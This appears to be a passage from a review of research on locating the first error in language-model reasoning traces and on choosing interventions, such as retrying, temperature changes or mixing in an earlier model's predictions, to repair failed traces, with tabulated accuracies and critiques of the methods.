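Alvarez and Baheri treat the hidden states of successive steps as a path. Their "teacher" subtracts the average state of the trace's correct steps, keeps the directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps, and measures the path's position, speed and changes of direction. A small network converts these measurements into an error score. The teacher requires labels showing which steps are correct, so it cannot be used on new traces. They therefore trained a "student" to imitate its scores from the hidden states alone. The table shows how often each method found the first error on PRM800K and ProcessBench, two sets of solutions with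 step labels.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 34.4% | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Token entropy | 46.3% | 43.8% |

On ProcessBench, the student does worse than token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and doesn't require hidden states. The PRM800K result also depends on training data from that set. A student trained on the other three datasets in the study found the first error in only 9.7% of PRM800K traces. Accuracy also fell from about 75% on the model that supplied the training states to between 27% and 35% on the other models.

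The teacher's inputs partly reveal the labels, because they include each step's distance from the average of the trace's correct steps. A step included in that average lies closer to it than a similar step that is left out. If the trace has only one correct step, that step is the average, and its distance is exactly zero. The teacher could use this to recognise correct steps in any model, whether or not the hidden states contain the stable error signal that Alvarez and Baheri infer from its consistent accuracy across models.

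First errors also seem to come much earlier than unrecoverable steps. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to label a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning steps on competition problems. Over 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid fell in the first 30% of the trace. When they sampled new continuations from the last valid step, at least one succeeded for more than 20% of the failed traces.

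The two findings are compatible if models often still have some chance of correcting an early error late in the trace. Lucky rollouts could also push the unrecoverable step later, which would widen its gap from the first error. But the models and problems differ, and nobody has measured both steps on the same traces. If the long gap is real, a monitor that stops each trace at its first error would stop many that the model could still have corrected.

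### Which failures can be repaired?

Even a perfect error detector helps only if the text before the error is worth keeping. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the failures of a model that solves about 28% of its problems. Only 32.9% of the failed traces contained a false equation that could be located, and in 51.6% of these it was in the first step. So at most 16% of the failed traces (0.329 × (1 − 0.516)) had a correct beginning to preserve. Telling the model what had gone wrong corrected 18.5% of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain second attempt.

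Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, asked which response works for which failure. They used token probabilities, not hidden states, from versions of Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters. Their data cover 1,423 problems in mathematics, science and code on which a model had failed at least once in ten attempts. Besides retrying, they tried raising the temperature at one point in the trace and mixing in the predictions of the model's earlier, pre-trained version:

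mixed score = 0.7 × current model's score + 0.3 × earlier model's score

Mixing in an earlier model's scores can change the ranking of possible next tokens, while retrying leaves it unchanged. If the current model gives "add" a score of 3 and "multiply" 2, and the earlier model gives them 0 and 4, then weighting the two models 0.7 and 0.3 produces mixed scores of 2.1 for "add" and 2.6 for "multiply", so "multiply" ranks first.

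Retrying was enough for 43% of the problems, and nothing worked for 20%. For the remaining 37%, retrying usually failed and at least one other intervention did better by five percentage points or more. The 43% can include both near misses and traces with an unrecoverable step, since a fresh attempt may succeed in either case.

The team then used a fixed rule, based on three features of the failed traces, to choose an intervention for each problem. Among problems where an intervention other than retrying could help, the rule succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% for retrying. But a system could identify these problems only after seeing the results of the interventions, and selecting them this way favours anything other than retrying. Over all 1,423 problems, the rule succeeded 37.3% of the time and retrying 37.2%. Picking the best intervention for each problem with hindsight would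 have given 51.4%, although some of that gain comes from choosing lucky results.
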